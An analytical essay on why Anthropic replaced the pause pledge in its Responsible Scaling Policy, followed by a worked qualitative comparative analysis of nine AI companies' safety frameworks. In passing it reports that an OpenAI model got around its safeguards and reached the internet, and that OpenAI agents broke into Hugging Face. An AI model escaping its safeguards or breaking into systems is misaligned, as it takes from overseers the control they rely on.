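Anthropic documented dropping its pause pledge more fully than OpenAI documented adopting a framework. It published the old and new texts of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a statement of its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, also described at length what he thought was wrong with the old version. But most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in how others see the decision.

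### What changed in the text

Before the change, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund quote this passage and trace how the policy's exception for competitors, present from the start, changed. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate.

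In version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises unconditionally to maintain the safeguards it already has against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security appears only among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix then lists three promises that depend on competitors:

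| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
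| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against a less careful rival, the situation Anthropic says it wrote the new version to prepare for.

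The old pledge was therefore already conditional, so the change to explain is the reversal of its default. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them only if rivals raise theirs or it has a clear lead.

### Five explanations

Each explanation is easier to test as a claim about what would have kept the pledge alive:

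- Competition: Anthropic would have kept the pledge if it had had no close rivals.
- Ambiguous thresholds: it would have kept the pledge if tests could show clearly when a model had become dangerous.
- Safeguards out of reach: it would have kept the pledge if it could have built the safeguards for the next thresholds alone and in time.
- Legal exposure: it would have kept the pledge if California's SB 53 had not obliged developers to follow their published frameworks.
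- Government pressure: it would have kept the pledge without its dispute with the US Defense Department, which was then pressing the company to lift limits on the military use of Claude.

All five could be true at once. Competition and out-of-reach safeguards even need each other. Let $p$ be the chance that a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, $d$ the length of the resulting pause in months, and $c$ what the company loses in each month of pause. The pledge then has an expected cost of

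$$p \times d \times c$$

Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic saw a 10% chance of a three-month pause, and in 2026 a 60% chance of a two-year pause. With these invented numbers, the expected cost rises 48-fold even if competition, which determines $c$, stays the same. Competition can therefore help explain the change even though it already existed in 2023. Either a lack of rivals (small $c$) or easy safeguards (small $p$) would keep the expected cost low, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the decision each factor explains.

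The effect of ambiguous thresholds depends on how the company handles doubt. Ambiguity would help a cynical company, which could leave the pledge in place and always declare the dangerous capability absent. It would make the pledge more burdensome for a cautious company, which would treat every doubtful case as crossing the threshold.

Legal exposure and government pressure might also have affected only the date or the wording of a change that Anthropic would have made anyway.

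### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version, with the pause pledge |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 widens the exception for competitors |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic full time to work on the policy, and begins pushing for the change at around this time |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the list of attackers that level-3 security must stop |
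| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its level-3 safeguards |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 replaces the pause pledge |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic issues version 3.1 |
| July 2026 | The policy reaches version 3.4 |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model |

The entry for Karnofsky rests on his own account, written when version 3.0 came out, that he had argued for the change for about a year. If that is right, the idea was circulating inside Anthropic months before SB 53 became law, which suggests that neither the law nor the government dispute was its origin. But Karnofsky was only one adviser, and Anthropic did not adopt his proposal for most of a year. The drafting may have been slow, or colleagues may have resisted until something changed their minds, possibly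 the new law or the political fight.

In May 2025, Anthropic loosened a hard requirement at about the moment it would have had to meet it. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the model, from the attackers that level-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic put that level into force the same month. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against insiders. Karnofsky has since called that protection unrealistic in the time the company had. This small precedent makes it more believable that Anthropic would also loosen harder requirements later.

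Statements from before the decision are valuable because nobody made them to justify it. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for transparency laws and warning of misuse. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his view that models without safeguards were "likely now approaching the point" where they could be useful to someone making biological weapons. This remark is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the pledge because the thresholds were close. Anthropic had already activated safeguards against that danger in May 2025 and kept them in version 3.0. The safeguards it stopped promising belong to higher thresholds.

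### The company's own reasons

Anthropic's announcement gives a combination of three reasons: a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds, an anti-regulatory political climate, and higher-level requirements that one company would struggle to meet alone.

Anthropic gives details about the ambiguity that an outsider could check. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived before such studies finished. This admission is more credible because it is somewhat embarrassing for a company that had built its policy on measurable thresholds. Still, ambiguity alone had not forced Anthropic to pause anything. It had switched on the safeguards as a precaution,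 at what it calls reasonable cost.

The claim about out-of-reach safeguards is harder to assess. Anthropic illustrates it with a report by RAND, a research organisation that ranks levels of protection for AI companies' model weights. RAND considers the top level, SL5, "currently not possible". But in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, not SL5, and Williams and Freund identify SL4 as the standard that moved from the company's commitments to its recommendations. RAND's judgement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is also out of reach.

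The old policy also left its higher levels largely undefined, so it did not set specific requirements that Anthropic could not meet. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It may be fairer to say that Anthropic expected any honest definition to require a long pause.

Anthropic's announcement lists the political climate among its reasons for the revision, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known and did not prompt it. He says the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. Both accounts could be right if the political climate made the old policy unworkable and the flaws determined when someone rewrote it. Even so, researchers should not treat "Anthropic's reasons" as a single set, because the people who wrote, approved and announced the policy may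 have had different ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that competition was the reason. An executive would probably say this even if it were not the real reason, since it makes the retreat look like a response to other people's recklessness. Suppose the chance of hearing it is 90% if competition was decisive and 70% if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which would raise a 50% prior that competition was decisive to 56%. The introduction to version 3.0 makes the same argument, so a researcher should not count the interview as independent confirmation.

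The appendix on competitors is better evidence because it concerns what Anthropic did. Anthropic kept the pledge for a situation in which it has no close rivals. A company that dropped its pledge because of rivals would have more reason to do this than one that simply disliked being bound. However, the remaining promise may barely constrain Anthropic. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

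Even if competition was decisive, it could have led Anthropic to drop the pledge for either of two reasons, and the policy text would be the same in both cases. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Critics point to money, since a long pause would also have lost the company customers and investors, and it sold shares to the public nine months later.

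### Karnofsky's account of pressure

The most informative testimony is about how the old policy affected judgement inside the company. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic extreme damage, because the policy would then have required it to stop or slow down alone. This created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

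The account links several of the explanations. The pressure arose because competition made a pause costly and because the safeguards would not be ready. It could influence findings because the thresholds were ambiguous, and it would have had little effect if the test results had been clear.

Karnofsky is far from a neutral witness. Karnofsky led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, and so has a reason to describe the change as improving a first draft rather than breaking a promise. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The story about pressure helps the case for the new policy, because it presents the old policy's strictness as a safety problem.

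However, an employee who only wanted to protect the company would be unlikely to volunteer that its risk assessments were under commercial pressure. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His testimony is probably reliable evidence that the pressure existed. It is less reliable on whether the pressure was what persuaded the board, or whether it changed any finding, since people are poor judges of their own bias.

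### Did SB 53 matter?

Version 3.0 appeared 54 days after SB 53 took effect, which fits the suspicion that the law gave companies a reason to loosen promises they might break.

But Anthropic addresses its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. This separation might mean that the company's lawyers were worried about legal exposure and wanted the ambitious promises kept out of the enforceable document. Once those promises were outside it, however, the law gave Anthropic much less reason to delete them.

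The dates of the two documents could help show how much the law mattered. If the compliance framework was already in place when the law took effect on 1 January, it had probably replaced the older policy as the enforceable document before Anthropic rewrote that policy. If lawyers planned the two documents together, the law looks more important. Williams and Freund, writing in the weeks after the change, say only that Anthropic had published the compliance framework "recently".

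The table gives illustrative ratios for whether Anthropic would have dropped the pledge by the end of February 2026 without SB 53. Values above 1 favour "yes", which would mean the law was not needed.

| Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky recalls pushing for the change months before the law passed | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Version 3.0 appeared 54 days after the law took effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
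| Anthropic handles its duties under the law in a separate document | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| All three together | 0.17 | 1.5 | 12 |

If we start from even odds, the middle values give a 60% chance that Anthropic would have dropped the pledge without the law. The low values give 14% and the high values 92%. So the public evidence leans slightly against the law having been necessary, but the law may still have been necessary.

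A single document could change the probability substantially. If a memo from spring 2025 showed that Anthropic's leaders had already agreed to drop the pledge, we might raise the first ratio from 2.5 to 20, and the probability would rise from 60% to 92%. If emails instead showed that lawyers had drafted the compliance framework and version 3.0 as one project, we might cut the third ratio from 1.5 to 0.3, and the probability would fall to 23%.

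The timing is the only public evidence linking the change to the dispute with the Defense Department. That dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, which Anthropic covers in a different document, its Usage Policy, so dropping the pause pledge would not have given officials what they were asking for. It might have been a gesture of goodwill, but nobody involved has described it that way, though private contacts with officials would rarely leave public traces. I would rank this explanation last, mainly because it doesn't plausibly explain how the pressure would have led to this particular edit.

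### What critics remember

After the change, several critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. One recalled employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Karnofsky replied to such claims that there were surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what.

These recollections are mostly evidence of what Anthropic had promised, and only indirectly of why it stopped. If staff sincerely described the pledge as binding, version 3.0 was a large change that needs a large cause, but the change was smaller if everyone understood that the company could rewrite the policy at will. Anthropic's employees may also have disagreed about whether the pledge was binding, which would explain why outsiders came away with such different impressions.

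Neither side's memory is fully reliable. People who feel betrayed will more easily recall being reassured, and people at a company that has changed its mind will more easily recall its caveats. The 2023 text is a written record, and its exception for competitors shows that the pledge was never absolute. Messages or talks from 2023 and 2024 would show what employees said without relying on memory.

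To test a theory, a prediction also needs to have been recorded before the event, because people may remember their forecasts as more precise than they were. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the company went back on its commitments and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. In a discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to remember that he had been right to "call it empty". Another reader wanted to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance.

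Even a correct early forecast would not necessarily identify the cause. Someone who predicted in 2024 that competition would lead Anthropic to abandon its pledge would deserve credit for predicting the outcome, but so would someone who expected lawyers or politicians to kill the pledge. To support one explanation over the others, a forecast has to include details that only that explanation predicts, such as which promises the company would keep.

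### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic published four more versions within about five months. This fits its description of the policy as something it improves as it learns, but a company wanting fewer constraints could also revise often. Version 3.1 kept the statement that the risks to society depend on many developers. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged the pause pledge weaker than before. So the change was not a temporary concession that Anthropic reversed when the political pressure eased.

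We can test Anthropic's stated reason, because a company that believes it cannot act safely alone should want rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund made this point soon after the change and thought Anthropic was lobbying for such rules less than its reasoning implied it should. In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on slowing down, but the only step it committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. We would expect these positions if the stated reason was sincere, but they are only moderate evidence, since a company gives up much less by asking for rules than by stopping, and a leading company may expect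 to cope with regulation better than its rivals.

The announcement of 30 November is a harder test, because this time Anthropic did slow down alone. News reports disagree about what it delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new models. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay that refers to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. I will treat it as a training delay because that is what the essay describes.

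Amodei presented the delay as costly, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, it joins OpenAI's two-week pause as evidence that competition does not always prevent a leading company from stopping. There are several reasons to doubt that the cost was large:

- The delay stops one training run and not the company's research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect.
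- A close rival had already slowed down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet.
- Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But other news may have moved the price, including weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

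The delay also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company needed to repair its reputation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes resignations by safety researchers, a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters, and a statement by a coalition of critics that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reports steps that look like bigger sacrifices than the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimated that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, far more than the training delay would.

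The reasoning behind the delay closely resembles that of the old pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that training the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so training had to wait. But this time Anthropic itself chose the standard, when to delay and for how long. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

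This suggests a sixth explanation, that Anthropic's leaders were willing to stop but wanted to decide for themselves when. Karnofsky comes close to saying this, arguing that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation but that nobody can specify it well enough in advance to commit to it. This explanation predicts small voluntary delays like the one in November, which a strict version of the competition explanation does not. But it does not easily explain the appendix, in which Anthropic kept a promise to delay if it had a clear lead. Competition and a wish for discretion may both have been necessary for Anthropic to drop the pledge.

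Events in November are an imperfect test of the February decision because conditions had changed. In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, both dating from that summer: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without those reasons, Anthropic might not have delayed anything in February.

### Records that could settle the question

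On the public evidence, the best explanation is that Anthropic expected to reach thresholds whose safeguards it could not build in time, and was unwilling to stop while rivals continued. Ambiguous thresholds probably made the problem worse. SB 53 may have affected the timing. I'd be fairly surprised if the dispute with the Defense Department turned out to have been necessary. Private records could test each part of this:

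| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's first proposal and dated drafts of version 3.0 | Whether the decision came before SB 53 and the government dispute |
| Papers that went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's board consults on changes to the policy | Which arguments reached the people who approved the change |
| Successive drafts of capability assessments | Whether any finding changed after someone pointed out that it would trigger a pause |
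| Security staff's estimates for reaching SL4 | Whether the safeguards were impossible or only expensive |
| Forecasts of what a pause would do to revenue and to safety research | Whether leaders worried more about losing money or losing influence over safety |
| Legal advice on SB 53 and drafts of the compliance framework | Whether lawyers asked for the pledge to go |
| Computing schedules for November 2026 to January 2027 | Whether the delayed training run had been ready to start |

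The capability assessments would be especially useful because they would show how staff applied the old pledge before anyone had to defend its removal. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold and later softened the finding, that would strongly support Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but it would also cast doubt on the claim that the pressure led to no unreasonable calls. If the drafts never changed, the pressure may have been more of a worry about the future.

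Outside evaluators may be able to see some of these records, because Anthropic has begun to give them access similar to an employee's. They could then compare the computing schedules with Amodei's account of the delay. The legal advice is probably privileged, and the board papers from early 2026 may come out only through a lawsuit or a leak.

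## Qualitative comparative analysis, worked through on nine AI companies

Anthropic seems to have retreated both because the safeguards were out of reach and because its rivals would not stop. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) could test whether the same combination of causes fits other companies. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced the method in *The Comparative Method* (1987) for studies with too many cases to discuss one by one and too few for ordinary statistics.

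Coders disagree about which companies have retreated, so this example uses a simpler outcome, whether a company has published a full safety framework. The cases are the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The analysis has only two conditions, so it can be done by hand.

### Coding the nine companies

A researcher starts by choosing conditions that might matter. One here is signing the Seoul commitments, which should matter if government pressure led companies to publish. The other is having an American parent company. None of the usual explanations is directly about nationality, but the nine companies divide so neatly along national lines that a study could hardly leave it out.

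The next step is calibration, which means deciding how fully each company belongs to the set that a condition defines. In a crisp set, the simplest kind, a company is either in (1) or out (0).

| Company | Signed in Seoul | American parent | Full framework by 3 June 2026 | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | May 2024 |
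| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | February 2025 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mistral | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

All seven signatories signed on 21 May 2024. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so a framework published after that date would not appear in the table.

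Even these simple codes involve choices. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and counts as American only because Alphabet owns it. If we coded companies by headquarters instead, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and Mistral would all be non-American signatories, but only Google DeepMind has a framework. QCA researchers call this a contradiction and usually look for a further condition that separates the cases.

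### The truth table

A truth table lists every possible combination of conditions and the cases that fit each one. Two conditions give four combinations, and $k$ conditions give $2^k$.

| Signed in Seoul | American parent | Companies | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 of 5 |
| Yes | No | Z.ai, Mistral | 0 of 2 |
| No | Yes | None | Unknown |
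| No | No | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 0 of 2 |

To test whether a condition is sufficient, the researcher asks how many of the cases that have it also have the outcome. Let $x_i$ be company $i$'s membership in the condition and $y_i$ its membership in the outcome. Two measures describe the fit:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sum_i \min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i x_i}\qquad\qquad\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_i \min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

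With crisp sets, $\min(x_i,y_i)$ is 1 only if the company has both the condition and the outcome. Seven companies signed and five of those published, so signing has a consistency of 5/7, or 0.71. Its coverage is 5/5, because every company that published had signed. Consistency and coverage are both 5/5 for having an American parent.

Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, recommend a minimum consistency of 0.85. By that standard, having an American parent company is sufficient for publishing a framework, but signing is not. Signing's consistency of 0.71 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 5 of all 9 companies (0.56) published a framework.

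To test whether a condition is necessary, the researcher divides by the sum of $y_i$ instead, which is the same calculation as coverage. Both conditions score 5/5, so both look necessary among these nine companies. But METR's list includes three frameworks from outside the United States, so an American parent is not necessary in general.

### Partial membership

Many conditions and outcomes come in degrees. With fuzzy sets, a company can have any membership score from 0 to 1. The researcher chooses three anchors: the points at which a company is fully in the set, fully out of it, and at the crossover between them, where membership is 0.5.

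Suppose the outcome is having a strong safety framework, measured by the grades the institute's reviewers gave for frameworks. An F is worth 0 points, a C 2 and a B 3. We could treat an F as fully out of the set and a B as fully in, with membership rising evenly between them. Or we could treat a C as fully in.

| Company | Grade for frameworks | Membership if a B is fully in | Membership if a C is fully in |
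|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Meta | C- | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| xAI | D | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0 | 0 |

The five American companies' memberships add up to 3.23 in the first version, so having an American parent has a consistency of 3.23/5, or 0.65. In the second, more generous version, they add up to 4.35, for a consistency of 0.87. Whether an American parent counts as sufficient for a strong framework therefore depends on whether we consider a C strong. The second version also leaves xAI at exactly 0.5, neither in the set nor out of it.

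These grades would be a poor choice of outcome variable for a real study of the Seoul commitments. The institute reports that companies without a framework still earned some credit for signing safety commitments, so the outcome would partly include the condition meant to explain it.

Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, points out that fuzzy-set scores matter for calculating relationships between sets but not for the later step of simplifying the truth table, where each case again counts as in or out. Rohlfing (2020) shows that the consistency formula also weights cases differently for crisp and fuzzy sets, so a relationship can look stronger or weaker simply because the researcher switched from crisp to fuzzy. The rest of the example uses crisp sets.

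### Simplifying the table

The last step uses Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write $S$ for signing and $U$ for having an American parent, with small letters for their absence. If two combinations both lead to the outcome and differ in only one condition, the researcher can drop that condition. If Z.ai and Mistral had published frameworks, for example, nationality would drop out for signatories:

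$$S\cdot U + S\cdot u = S$$

In fact only one combination led to publication, signed and American, so there is nothing to combine it with. The researcher can stop there, which gives the conservative solution:

$$S\cdot U \rightarrow \text{framework}$$

To simplify further, the researcher has to assume something about the combination that no company has. If an American company that had not signed would also have published, then signing makes no difference and drops out. This gives the parsimonious solution:

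$$S\cdot U + s\cdot U = U \rightarrow \text{framework}$$

Both solutions fit the nine companies perfectly, with consistency and coverage of 5/5, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The conservative solution requires no assumption about the missing company, but reading it to mean that American companies needed to sign assumes that the missing company would not have published.

The researcher can also produce an intermediate solution by making only assumptions that fit existing theory. If we expect signing to encourage publication, we can't easily justify assuming that a company would have published without signing, so we would keep signing in the solution. A researcher who thinks that signing was an empty gesture would drop it and get "American" from the same table.

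The choice can matter a lot in larger studies. In an example from *QCA extensions*, a chapter of an online guide to QCA software, the solution without assumptions about missing cases has three combinations of two or three conditions each. With such assumptions, the solution is just two conditions, each sufficient alone.

The parsimonious solution also conflicts with the earlier finding about necessity. If no company publishes without signing, then an American company that had not signed would not have published, yet the parsimonious solution assumes that it would. Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed an "enhanced standard analysis" that rules out such contradictory assumptions. Cooper and Glaesser, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, argue that this procedure creates problems of its own. Here, signing may look necessary only because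 the nine include no American company that didn't sign, so we would be using a result of that gap to decide what to assume about the missing case.

### Filling the gap with earlier dates

The combination is missing only because we coded every company in June 2026. At the end of 2023, the Seoul commitments did not exist yet, so all five American companies were non-signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by then, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not.

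If we count each company once at each date, we have 18 observations and no empty row:

| Signed in Seoul | American parent | End of 2023 | June 2026 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Yes | No | – | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2 of 5 | – | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The assumption behind the parsimonious solution no longer holds, because only two of the five American non-signatories had published. Both solutions become "signed and American". This is some evidence that the summit mattered for Meta and xAI, which published after it.

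The evidence is weak because much else changed between the two dates. Models became more capable, regulation became more imminent, and by 2025 companies had several frameworks to copy. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit, so it had not yet signed but probably knew what it would be signing. A company that had no chance to sign also differs from one that declined. Apple may be the closest real example of an American company that declined, if we count it as a frontier developer, and it has no framework.

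### A third condition

Mistral has defended its safety record by pointing to its openness, so a researcher might add open-weight release as a third condition. This doubles the possible combinations to eight, but there are still only nine companies. When many combinations have no real cases, social scientists call the problem limited diversity.

The number of combinations with no company depends on the definition of the open-weight condition. If the condition is having ever released an open-weight language model, every company except Anthropic meets it, including OpenAI and Google, and four of the eight combinations have no company. The conservative solution is still "signed and American" and the parsimonious one is still "American".

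But researchers often take the sensible precaution of ignoring combinations with only one case, to avoid basing a conclusion on a single odd company. Here that would remove Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework. The four remaining American companies have all released open weights, so the conservative solution would become "signed, American and has released open weights", even though the added condition almost certainly didn't contribute to the outcome.

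Alternatively, the condition could be whether the company's flagship model, the one the institute assessed, has open weights. The flagships of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do, and those of the five American companies do not. Five of the eight combinations are then missing, and there are two parsimonious solutions:

$$U \rightarrow \text{framework}\qquad\text{or}\qquad o \rightarrow \text{framework}$$

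where $o$ means that the flagship's weights are closed. Among these nine companies, "American" and "closed flagship" pick out exactly the same five, so QCA cannot separate them. The dates can. When Meta published its framework in February 2025, its best models were open-weight Llama models, so a closed flagship was not necessary for adoption.

The problem gets worse quickly as conditions are added. Four conditions would give 16 combinations, at least seven of them without a company. Testing all six candidate explanations for safety commitments together would give 64 combinations, at least 55 of them empty.

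### What "American" might stand for

If the pattern reflects a cause, nationality must stand for something that the American companies have and the other four lack, since having an American parent company does not in itself produce a safety framework. The table shows scores for some more specific conditions, based on the institute's data and the list of White House signatories.

| Condition | Companies that have it | Consistency | Coverage |
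|---|---|---|---|
| American parent | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signed the 2023 White House commitments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Part of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share safety information | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Signed at least part of the EU code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral | 0.80 | 0.80 |
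| Signed in Seoul | All except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The White House commitments came before all five frameworks, so they could have helped cause four of them. They do not explain xAI's, because xAI never signed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced its agreement in 2025, and companies signed the EU code the same year. Both came after at least three of the frameworks, so companies' scores on them may reflect a general willingness to make safety commitments.

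California's SB 53 cannot directly explain why being American goes with adopting a framework, because all five frameworks came before the law. But since January 2026 it has given large developers a reason to keep their frameworks. Coding the companies as of June 2026 therefore mixes the reasons for adopting a framework with the reasons for keeping it.

Leaders' beliefs might also explain which companies have a framework, but a leader's public alarm is not sufficient. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Z.ai has no framework, even though its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute found that no leader of the five American companies had endorsed that statement.

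The explanation may lie with the four companies that did not publish frameworks. The institute's reviewers thought the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for leaving safety to the government. A company may see little point in writing its own rules if the state writes them. That would not explain Mistral, which is French, so the four may lack frameworks for different reasons.

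The selection of companies also makes the national pattern look more consistent than it is. The institute chose developers of the most capable models and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Naver, G42 and Cohere, the three non-American companies with frameworks, are not among the nine.

### Could the pattern be chance?

Stanley Lieberson criticised QCA for ignoring chance, as he had earlier criticised Mill's methods. Gibson and Vann report that he suggested shuffling the data at random to see whether QCA still produces a solution. Ragin and Benoît Rihoux replied that researchers' usual thresholds for consistency and for the number of cases would filter out random patterns.

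If nationality had nothing to do with publishing, all 126 ways of distributing the five frameworks among the nine companies would be equally likely. Only one gives them to exactly the five American companies, so the probability of that result is 1/126, or 0.8%. In 21 of the 126, all five frameworks go to signatories, so signing would look necessary for publishing one time in six by chance alone.

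However, QCA searches through many possible claims. With two conditions there are eight: each condition, its absence, and the four combinations. The simplest correction multiplies the probability by the number of claims, which raises 0.8% to 6.3%. With three conditions there are 26 claims, and the corrected figure is 21%. This overcorrects when the claims overlap, as they do here, but some correction is necessary. *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) developed a shuffling test that allows for multiple claims and used it to re-examine a study of why some Arab Spring protests succeeded. It found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

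Gibson and Vann ran QCA on a very large number of random data sets of 10 to 60 cases, so any solution it found was spurious. Requiring one more case for each combination roughly halved the odds of getting a solution. A higher consistency threshold also helped, but not when the outcome was very common. If 90% of cases have the outcome, almost any combination will have a consistency of about 0.9, so a threshold of 0.85 offers little protection. Other things being equal, adding cases made spurious solutions slightly more likely, the opposite of what happens in most statistical methods.

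Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, added a variable of random numbers to each of three published fuzzy-set studies. The random variable became part of a supposedly sufficient combination in 75% of runs for a study of South Korean welfare spending, 99% for one of Latin American trade reform, and 100% for one of European foreign policy.

To see how this can happen with the nine companies, suppose we toss a coin for each one and add the result as a condition. If the five American companies get both heads and tails, the coin drops out of the conservative solution. If they all get the same result, which happens one time in 16, the coin stays in, and the solution becomes something like "signed, American and heads". But if we had used enough other conditions to give each of the five its own combination, no combination would include both heads and tails, so the coin would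 always stay in. Studies with many conditions and few cases are therefore especially likely to include irrelevant conditions, at least in the conservative solution.

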